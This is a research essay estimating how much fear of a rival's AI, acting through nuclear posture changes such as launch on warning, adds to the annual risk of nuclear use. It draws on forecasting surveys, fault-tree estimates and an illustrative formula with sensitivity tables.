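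The median multiplier of 1 for submarine tracking is some evidence against a large effect, since people who expected exposed submarines to push states towards hair-trigger alert would presumably have raised their forecasts. But the median can be 1 even when many people expect a change. It was also 1 for an accidental detonation, yet 49 per cent of specialists would have raised their forecast after such an accident. About 15 per cent of participants would have lowered theirs, expecting governments to treat the accident as a warning. Many participants thought submarine tracking would affect the risk, but they disagreed about the direction.

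Small effects would also be hard to detect. Someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent is unlikely to report a change to 5.3 per cent, although that would be a 6 per cent rise in total risk. The question also covered only a real loss of reliability in submarines, leaving out mobile launchers and the case in which leaders fear a tracking system that doesn't work.

Williams and colleagues did find small increases for two related developments: growth in the global warhead stockpile, and entanglement, meaning that conventional and nuclear forces share bases, missiles or command systems. Under the same heading, they asked whether nuclear forces would become more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats, including better data analysis that helps an enemy find mobile missiles and submarines.

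### Policies on AI and launch decisions

The second questionnaire covered policies, and participants had to count only the effects each policy would cause. Under one policy, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly assess the risks of AI models in nuclear command systems and agree not to use high-risk ones. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent.

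Taken literally, the specialists' answers imply that at least a fifth of nuclear risk comes from a state's own use of AI in its command systems. That share is probably too high. If the six general policies in the questionnaire worked independently, the specialists' median estimates would combine to a 65 per cent reduction, but when asked about all six together they expected 50 per cent. Either the policies overlap or people overrate a measure when they consider it alone. The expected absolute reductions were small. The median specialist expected the AI policy to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, or about 0.025 points a year, and the median superforecaster by 0.04 points, or 0.002 a year.

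The policy would do little to reduce fear of a rival's AI, because AI that tracks missile launchers doesn't have to be part of any nuclear command system. It could help indirectly if it made leaders worry less about a rival's automated launch decisions.

Another policy is a failsafe review, in which each nuclear-armed government would look for ways that false alarms, malfunctions or human error could lead to a launch, and plan how to prevent them. The median specialist expected such reviews to cut the risk by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster expected a cut of 10 per cent. Participants who expected little from the reviews argued that accidents are a small part of the total risk. The median specialist expected that ending the American president's sole authority to order a launch would cut the risk by 10 per cent, and the median superforecaster expected 3 per cent. However, 8 per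 cent of specialists and 11 per cent of superforecasters thought this change would raise the risk, because a slower American response would make deterrence less credible.

Some participants also considered whether it would help if the United States or Russia gave up launch on warning. These were two of eight policies on Russia and NATO, and each person in that group assessed only three, so few people assessed any one policy. For example, only 25 specialists assessed a successor to the New START treaty. Williams and colleagues advise caution with results from groups this small.

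### Earlier surveys

Forecasters have answered similar questions since the 1990s, but about events of very different sizes. Williams and colleagues collected the main surveys and converted the results to annual rates. The table adds their own survey and a second question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and published its results on nuclear weapons in 2023.

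| Survey | Respondents | Event | Median forecast | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Tetlock, 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used on military or civilian targets by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| Senator Richard Lugar, 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Project for the Study of the 21st Century (PS21), 2015 | 50 security experts | A nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War | 5% over 25 years, or 6.8% by 2030 | 0.2% or 0.45% |
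| Tournament, 2022 | 12 or 13 nuclear experts | More than a tenth of humanity killed, by 2050 | 3.4% | 0.12% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 4 nuclear experts | A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people, by 2030 | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Tournament, 2022 | 37 superforecasters | The same | 4% | 0.5% |
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 110 specialists | More than 10 million killed, before 2045 | 5% | 0.25% |
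| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% | 0.05% |

The PS21 row has two figures because Williams and colleagues describe that result in two ways. The Lugar respondents gave by far the highest rate, and the ten years they were asked about passed without a nuclear attack. That is weak evidence against their forecast, since they thought there was an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

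The superforecasters' figures are hard to reconcile with one another. They gave nearly the same annual rate for an event that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, as for one that meets the 2024 survey's threshold of 10 million deaths. In 2022 they put the rate for a nuclear weapon killing more than 1,000 people at 0.5 per cent a year. In 2024 the superforecasters' medians for deliberate and inadvertent detonations added up to only about 0.1 per cent a year, even though those questions set no minimum number of deaths.

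Timing may explain part of the difference. The 2022 forecasts closed at the end of October, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, and some teams in the tournament thought the period unusually dangerous. The two groups of superforecasters also differed. Whatever the cause, superforecasters' estimates of the background rate can change by a factor of five within 18 months, even before considering AI.

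Participants in the tournament also estimated which state would be the first, by 2030, to use a nuclear weapon against a nuclear-armed rival or its ally. The superforecasters' median was 1 per cent for Russia, 0.35 per cent for North Korea, 0.2 per cent each for India and Pakistan, and 0.15 per cent for China. China's new silos are one of the likelier cases of a posture change influenced by fear of AI, but few forecasters expected China to fire first. The question didn't cover the danger that Chinese missiles on alert would make an American officer more likely to believe a false warning.

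### Why the forecasts are lower than the fault-tree estimates

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate a median annual probability of 0.9 per cent for a mistaken launch by the United States or Russia, or 0.3 per cent if leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis. In 2024, specialists estimated the annual probability of inadvertent use by any state at 0.23 per cent, and superforecasters estimated it at 0.02 per cent.

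Different definitions explain little of this gap. The catastrophe forecasts require 10 million deaths, but a large mistaken salvo between the United States and Russia would probably kill that many. Those forecasts also include deliberate wars and every other nuclear-armed state, which should make them higher than a figure for mistaken launches by two countries. The question about inadvertent detonations uses the same definition as the fault tree and covers more states, but its forecasts are still lower.

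The starting assumptions matter more. With no cases to draw on, Barrett and colleagues assumed a high chance that a leader would launch in response to a convincing false alarm, whereas many forecasters started from how often nuclear war has happened. The most common base rate in the 2022 tournament was zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were too small to count as catastrophes under the tournament's definition. Forecasters then adjusted upwards by very different amounts. One team noted that the choice of base rate alone could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more.

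If the fault tree assumed a 5 per cent chance of launch after a false alarm, its mean would fall to about 0.25 per cent a year, close to the specialists' median for inadvertent use. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how a leader would react to a false alarm. The alarms of 1983 and 1995 give some support to forecasters who think leaders are cautious, but two cases are too few to tell whether the chance of launch is one in five or one in a hundred.

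Eighty years without nuclear use support low forecasts less than many participants seem to assume. The chance of such a period is 67 per cent at an annual rate of 0.5 per cent and 96 per cent at 0.05 per cent, so the record favours the lower rate by a factor of only 1.4. Forecasters also disagreed about how much weight to give near misses. Those who gave them more weight tended to have higher forecasts, but the tournament teams acknowledged that any adjustment for near misses was subjective.

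Comparing medians makes the difference between methods look simpler than it is. A quarter of the specialists put the probability of a catastrophe before 2045 at 18.5 per cent or more, so the mean for all the specialists must be at least 6.1 per cent, even if all the other estimates were as low as the quartiles allow. It is probably well above that. The fault tree's results are skewed in the same way. A planner who wants the expected number of nuclear wars needs the mean, which depends heavily on a few high estimates.

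### Forecasts of AI catastrophe in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked them to estimate the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years in each of two scenarios. In the first, AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant. In the second, it progresses rapidly and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers.

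| AI-related catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Applying the fivefold increase to nuclear risk would be a mistake. The catastrophes include every way AI might kill a tenth of humanity, but a war that began because a Chinese or Russian general feared American AI might not even count, since the general's decision would be the immediate cause. The experts were specialists in AI, and they compared two levels of AI progress rather than a world with fear of AI and a world without it.

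The rest of the survey shows how hard it would be to extract a nuclear figure. With rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 per cent, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. With slow progress, experts attributed about 30 per cent of the total risk to AI. If the AI risk is 2 per cent, the total is roughly 7 per cent, which also leaves about 5 points for other causes. These figures are rough because medians don't subtract or divide exactly. Forecasters who counted a nuclear war caused by fear of AI under "other causes" apparently expected little change between the two scenarios. Any who counted it as AI-related would have included it in the fivefold rise in AI risk, where we can't separate it from everything else. Some forecasters thought AI was so closely tied to other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to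 imagine.

Participants in the 2022 tournament listed the effect of transformative AI among the main uncertainties about nuclear risk, along with the strength of the nuclear taboo and the likelihood of war between great powers.

### What forecasts of nuclear use can support

Williams and colleagues point out that most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill concerns forecasts one to six months ahead. Nobody can check a forecast of nuclear catastrophe that quickly. Superforecasters gave a 99 per cent chance that no catastrophe would happen before 2045, and specialists gave 95 per cent, so if none happens, we will have learned almost nothing about which group was right.

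The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) makes the same point about calibration, which would require many more cases of nuclear use and near misses than history provides. It also cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon in London during the following month. Their answers ranged from 0.02 per cent to 0.000000005 per cent, a factor of about 4 million.

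The Carnegie researchers wanted to know whether detailed scenarios would reduce this kind of disagreement. In 2024 they held three workshops, on American crises with North Korea, Russia and China, and 36 experts completed the exercise. In each workshop, participants considered four invented crises set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths, and estimated the probability of moving from each stage to the next. The stages included 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, its use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American nuclear use and an attack on an American state. They could also estimate the chance of skipping a stage.

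This method shows where people disagree, but it also multiplies their disagreements. If one expert's estimate is three times another's at each of four steps, their estimates for the whole path differ by a factor of 81. The Carnegie Endowment researchers found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty". They attribute it mainly to real disagreement about how escalation works and less to faults in forecasting as a method.

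An annual rate also gives little information about the risk in a particular crisis. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled its troops in Kherson. That estimate could have been right even if the annual rate was below 1 per cent, because it depended on an encirclement that might not happen, and did not. If a posture change mainly affects the risk in such crises, asking forecasters about a whole decade is a poor way to detect its effect.

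The choice of participants limits what surveys can show, especially about fear. The fear that matters here is that of leaders and planners in Moscow, Beijing and Pyongyang, but the 2024 survey mostly records what outsiders think. Few of its specialists came from eastern Europe or eastern Asia, though 15 per cent were born in Pakistan, and the questionnaires were only in English. Most worked at universities and think tanks, and few worked in government.

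Williams and colleagues had no outcomes to check the forecasts against, so they asked participants to predict the median specialist's answers. The third of specialists who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25 per cent, against 2 per cent for the best third. This might be a reason to distrust the highest forecasts. But specialists who were better at predicting their colleagues' answers about events before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe, so the test doesn't clearly favour the high or the low forecasts.

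The workshops may be more useful for their qualitative results. The Carnegie Endowment researchers concluded that reducing the likelihood of nuclear alerts, which they call a neglected area, could do much to prevent all-out nuclear war. Participants said an adversary might raise its alert level to coerce an opponent, impress its own public or respond to a threat to the survival of its nuclear forces, among other reasons. Fear of AI could strengthen the last of these. But participants disagreed on whether an alert would come before or after the first 100 deaths, and on how much concern about the survival of nuclear forces would contribute to a decision to use them first.

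## A calculation from fear of AI to added annual risk

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much fear of a rival's AI, by changing nuclear posture, adds to the annual probability of nuclear use. Most writers give only the direction of the effect. An article for the World Economic Forum (2018), for example, warns that fear of an AI-assisted disarming strike would bring nuclear war closer, but doesn't estimate how much closer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) discusses the benefits and dangers of AI in early warning but doesn't quantify either.

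The published estimates cover more than posture changes driven by fear of AI. Oliver Guest's figures for Rethink Priorities imply a rise of at most 22.5 per cent over 30 years from the two pathways most likely to involve such changes. In *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, Owen Cotton-Barratt's guess of a tenfold rise or a tenfold fall covers every effect of rapid AI progress, and he says he is not very confident in any estimate of the absolute risk. A rough estimate for posture changes alone is still possible if its guesses are easy to see and replace.

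### The formula

For one posture change, the formula is

added annual rate = Σ (baseline rate × q × f × (m − 1))

where the sum runs over the routes to nuclear use, and

- the baseline rate is the annual rate of nuclear use by that route if no state makes the change;
- q is the chance that the change is in force in the year in question;
- f is the chance that a change in force would be absent that year without fear of AI;
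- m is the risk multiplier for that route.

Multiplying q by f gives the chance that the change is in force because of fear. The formula uses m − 1 because only the added risk counts. A change with an m of 1 has no effect on the risk from that route, and one with an m below 1 lowers it.

The value of f depends on the year. If fear of AI only makes a posture change happen earlier, f is 1 from the change until the year it would have happened anyway, and 0 after that.

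The multiplier applies to the world's total rate for a route, so a multiplier for one country has to be scaled down. In the false-alarm model, a country that switches from launch on warning only in crises to launch on warning all year raises its calm-time risk about 2.7 times. Half its risk comes from crises and doesn't change, so its total risk rises by a factor of 1.85. If only the United States or only Russia switched, their combined risk would rise by a factor of about 1.4. A third state with similar systems and launch on warning only in crises, as the model assumes for the other two, would raise the total by a factor of 1.5 if it had one rival and 1.75 if it had two. If it adopted launch on warning all year, the factors would be about 1.9 and 2.2.

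### Three illustrative cases

Suppose the posture change is that one or more major nuclear powers adopt launch on warning as a standing practice. The baseline annual probability is 0.10 per cent for inadvertent use and 0.15 per cent for deliberate and unauthorised use combined. Both figures lie between the annual rates implied by the superforecasters' and the specialists' forecasts of a detonation before 2030.

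All the other inputs are illustrative. In the middle case, q is 0.5 because the evidence on China fits a standing plan to launch on warning about as well as it fits a plan for quick launch in a crisis. The value of f is 0.2 because the link between AI and any posture change is weak and rests on inference. The multiplier of 2 for inadvertent use is slightly higher than the model gives if both the United States and Russia adopted the posture all year. The multiplier of 0.9 for the other routes assumes that better deterrence slightly outweighs the added danger of an unauthorised launch.

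| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance that the change is in force | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| f, part due to fear of AI | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| m for inadvertent use | 1.3 | 2 | 5 |
| m for other use | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Effect on inadvertent use (percentage points a year) | +0.0009 | +0.0100 | +0.16 |
| Effect on other use (percentage points a year) | −0.0009 | −0.0015 | 0 |
| Net added rate (percentage points a year) | 0 | +0.0085 | +0.16 |
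| Share of the new total | 0 | about 3% | about 39% |

In the middle case, fear of AI adds one expected nuclear use about every 12,000 years. In the high case, it adds one every 625 years, which raises the probability of nuclear use over a decade by 1.6 percentage points. The total rate of nuclear use rises by 3.4 per cent in the middle case and 64 per cent in the high case. Guest's ceiling of 22.5 per cent falls between the two.

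The high case is hard to reach. A multiplier of 5 would require leaders everywhere to become five times as likely to launch on a serious false alarm (for example, 25 per cent instead of 5 per cent), or several states to change posture at once. In the low case, fear of AI rarely causes the posture change, and the change prevents almost as much risk as it adds, so the two small effects nearly cancel.

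The shares in the table are the added risk divided by the baseline plus that addition. The actual total would also include risk from states that make the same change for other reasons. Including that risk raises the total in the high case from 0.41 to 0.57 per cent a year and lowers the share due to fear of AI from 39 to 28 per cent. In the middle case, the share stays at about 3 per cent.

The added risk is a larger share of the risk of catastrophe than of the risk of any nuclear use, because a mistaken launch by a major power would probably involve many warheads. Suppose half of inadvertent uses and a fifth of the others led to more than 10 million deaths. Both fractions are invented. The middle case would then add about 0.005 percentage points to a catastrophe rate of 0.08 per cent a year, a share of between 5 and 6 per cent.

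### A check on the multipliers

The 2024 survey by Williams and colleagues can be used to check m. In it, 16 specialists and 11 superforecasters estimated how much the risk of catastrophe would fall if Russia or the United States gave up launch on warning. The median specialist expected a 22 per cent reduction if Russia did so and a 20 per cent reduction if the United States did. The median superforecaster expected reductions of 6 and 3 per cent, respectively.

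If adopting launch on warning has the opposite effect to giving it up, the specialists' figure for Russia implies that the posture multiplies the total risk by 1.28. With the baseline used here and a multiplier of 0.9 for other use, that implies a multiplier of about 1.9 for inadvertent use, very close to the middle case. The superforecasters' figure for Russia implies about 1.3, as in the low case. The comparison is only rough, because the survey asked about a larger event rather than any use of nuclear weapons, and few people answered these questions.

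The high case looks extreme by this test. If the change happened, the total risk would rise by a factor of 2.6, from 0.25 to 0.65 per cent a year. But a quarter of the specialists thought the total risk would at least halve if Russia gave up launch on warning, which is a factor of 2 or more in the opposite direction, so a few of them might accept 2.6.

The specialists' absolute forecasts suggest a smaller effect. The median specialist expected the Russian change to lower the probability of catastrophe before 2045 by 0.4 percentage points, or about 0.02 points a year. Multiplying the annual figure by the middle values of q and f gives 0.002 points a year, about a quarter of the middle case. The two estimates differ partly because the median absolute change is not equal to the median percentage change multiplied by the median forecast.

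### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input of the middle case at a time. The first four rows use the values from the low and high cases. The last two use published estimates for the baseline. For inadvertent use, these run from the superforecasters' 0.02 per cent to the false-alarm model's median of 0.9 per cent. For other use, they run from the superforecasters' 0.10 per cent to the specialists' 0.36 per cent.

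| Input changed | Added rate at the lower value | Added rate at the higher value | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| q: 0.3 or 0.8 | 0.0051 | 0.0136 | 2% or 5% |
| f: 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.0043 | 0.0213 | 2% or 8% |
| m for inadvertent use: 1.3 or 5 | 0.0015 | 0.0385 | 0.6% or 13% |
| m for other use: 0.8 or 1 | 0.0070 | 0.0100 | 3% or 4% |
| Baseline for inadvertent use: 0.02% or 0.9% | 0.0005 | 0.0885 | 0.3% or 8% |
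| Baseline for other use: 0.10% or 0.36% | 0.0090 | 0.0064 | 4% or 1% |

The baseline for inadvertent use changes the added rate most, by a factor of more than 170, so research into how many nuclear wars fear of AI might cause should focus on how often false alarms could lead to a launch. The share of the danger attributable to AI depends most on the multiplier for inadvertent use, and estimating it better would mean studying how much a posture change multiplies that risk.

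Both questions depend on the same facts about warning systems. Barrett and colleagues tested which uncertainties most affected their estimate of mistaken launches. The important ones included how long leaders have to decide, whether an apparent attack comes from land or from a submarine, and how likely a leader is to launch in response to a false alarm. A state's choices made out of fear of AI could affect all three.

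Changing q or f can make the answer larger or smaller but can't change its sign. The sign depends on whether the added danger of a mistake outweighs the deterrent benefit:

0.10 × (m for inadvertent use − 1) > 0.15 × (1 − m for other use)

If the posture change multiplies the risk of deliberate and unauthorised use by 0.9, it raises total risk when it multiplies the risk of inadvertent use by more than 1.15. If launch on warning prevented a third of all deliberate and unauthorised use, which seems far too optimistic, the break-even multiplier for inadvertent use would be 1.5. The model's multiplier is slightly lower, at about 1.4, when only the United States or Russia adopts the posture all year. Someone who believed deterrence was that strong could therefore accept the false-alarm model's estimate and still expect no net increase in risk.

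The middle case is also lower than the average over plausible inputs. If q, f and the two multipliers each independently take their low, middle or high value with equal probability, the average added rate over the 81 combinations is 0.023 points a year. This is nearly three times the middle case because a few combinations of high values contribute most of the total. An estimate of expected harm should use this kind of average.

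### Several changes at once

A frightened state will probably make more than one change. If two changes affect different steps on the same path to a launch, their effects multiply. For example, launch on warning all year would make the calm-time risk 2.7 times as high by exposing leaders to more alarms. If fear also raised the chance of a launch from one in three to one in two, the risk would rise by another factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 4. If the changes create separate paths, the rates add, as when China and Russia each adopt a riskier posture and each might make its own mistake.

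When two posture changes each multiply the risk, fear of AI adds more risk through both together than the sum of what it adds through each alone. Suppose both changes have the middle case's values for inadvertent use and happen independently. With fear, each has a 50 per cent chance of doubling the risk, so the expected rate is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times the baseline. Without fear, each has a 40 per cent chance, so the expected rate is 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 times the baseline. Fear therefore adds 0.29 times the baseline, or 0.029 percentage points a year, compared with 0.020 if the two effects were added.

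These changes may overlap. For instance, once a state launches on a single warning, it gains less by also shortening its launch procedure. The 2024 survey gives mixed evidence on this. Specialists expected six policies together to reduce risk by less than their separate estimates implied, but superforecasters expected a slightly larger reduction, 42 per cent instead of 36.

One state's posture change can also provoke another's. If the change in the middle case had a 30 per cent chance of leading a rival to make one that doubled the risk of inadvertent use again, the expected multiplier for that risk would rise from 2 to 2.6, and the net added rate from 0.0085 to 0.0145 points a year. The rival's change counts towards the risk from fear of AI even if the rival never thought about AI, because it would not have happened without the original fear.

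### Attribution when causes combine

The value of f depends on how fear of AI combines with other motives. Suppose a state adopts a posture that adds 0.10 percentage points to the annual risk of nuclear use, and the two possible causes are American missile defence and fear of American AI. One measure of each cause's responsibility is how much of that added risk would disappear without it. Another is its Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a total among its causes. The Shapley value is the average increase in risk when that cause is introduced, taken over every possible order of introducing the causes.

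| How the causes combine | Risk that disappears without fear of AI | Risk that disappears without missile defence | Split credit: AI | Split credit: missile defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Both are needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Missile defence is enough, AI makes no difference | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

If either cause alone is enough to produce the posture, removing one leaves the posture in place, so neither seems responsible for any of the risk. If both are needed, each is responsible for all of the risk, and the shares add up to 200 per cent. Splitting the risk between the causes makes the shares add up to 100 per cent, but it assigns AI the same 0.05 points in both situations, even though calming the fear of AI would remove none of the risk in the first and all of it in the second.

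The removal test is more useful for deciding what to do, and the formula uses it. Split credit is better for a published breakdown of nuclear risk by cause, where the shares have to add up to the total. Comparing AI's share from one method with missile defence's share from the other is misleading.

The removal test has a weakness when a posture has three or more causes. Suppose missile defence, accurate conventional weapons and AI all worry Russian planners, and any two of these worries would be enough for them to adopt launch on warning. Removing one leaves the other two, so each has a removal share of zero. But if an arms control treaty ended the worry about missile defence, the posture would depend on both remaining worries, and AI's removal share would rise from zero to 100 per cent. The value of f therefore describes AI's role in a particular strategic situation and can change even if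 AI does not.

Averaging f over the possible motives accounts for uncertainty about them. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI made no difference to a posture change, a 30 per cent chance that AI and another motive were each enough, and a 20 per cent chance that both were needed. The removal test gives an f of 0.2, as in the middle case. Splitting the credit gives 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, which raises the added rate from 0.0085 to 0.0106 points a year. The choice of method matters much less here than the multiplier. It would matter more if the chance that each motive was enough were 80 per cent and the chance that AI made no difference were zero. Splitting the credit would then give an f of 0.5, two and a half times the removal figure.

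### Whether invented numbers help

One objection is that most of these inputs are invented, so the results are too. Some nuclear risk researchers share part of this worry. Baum and colleagues modeled 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war might start but declined to assign them probabilities, because that would require considerable guesswork and the results would probably be quite mistaken. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that numerical estimates can look more certain than they are. Their participants also found the questions hard. The researchers had to drop at least one forecast from 50 of the 151 because it was incoherent or contradicted the participant's written reasoning.

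If someone instinctively picks values a little too low for q, f and m − 1, the errors compound because the formula multiplies them. Halving all three makes the result for inadvertent use one-eighth of what it should be. The formula can also leave out whole routes to war, such as a preventive attack by a state that expects to fall behind in AI and has changed nothing in its nuclear posture. That omission is deliberate here, but overlooking an effect of a posture change would also bias the result downward.

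The usual alternative is to describe the risk in words, but a verbal description still depends on a guess about the probability and makes that guess harder to see. Williams and colleagues recount that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success of the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion at 30 per cent but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that the odds were favourable. They also cite a 2018 survey in which readers assigned probabilities from 20 to 80 per cent to the phrase "a real possibility", and a study in which forecasts became less accurate when researchers replaced precise numbers with broader ranges resembling verbal descriptions.

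Barrett and colleagues rounded their estimates to one significant figure to avoid a false impression of precision. Rounded the same way, the middle case adds about 0.01 percentage points a year, and the three cases range from zero to 0.2 percentage points.

Even inputs this rough rule some claims out, given the baseline used here:

- **Fear of AI causes at least half of nuclear risk.** With the high case's values for q and f and no change in the other routes, the posture would have to multiply inadvertent use by more than 7. Nothing in the false-alarm models or the forecasts supports so large a multiplier for the whole world.
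- **Fear of AI, acting through posture changes, makes nuclear use ten times as likely.** Even if the changes were certain and due entirely to fear, they would have to multiply inadvertent use by more than 23.
- **The effect is below 1 per cent of nuclear risk.** This is possible, but someone who accepts the middle case's other inputs must believe that launch on warning multiplies inadvertent use by less than 1.4. The median specialist in the 2024 survey seems to disagree, while the median superforecaster seems to agree.

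Experience won't show which case is right, because even another 400 years without nuclear use would favour the baseline rate of 0.25 per cent over the high case's 0.41 per cent by a factor of less than two. The calculation is more useful for finding where analysts disagree than for resolving the disagreement. Two analysts who call the danger "serious" and "minor" may never discover what they disagree about. If they instead put the added risk at 0.16 and 0.01 percentage points, they can compare inputs and might find that they agree about Chinese launch procedures but differ widely on how readily a frightened leader would believe a false alarm.
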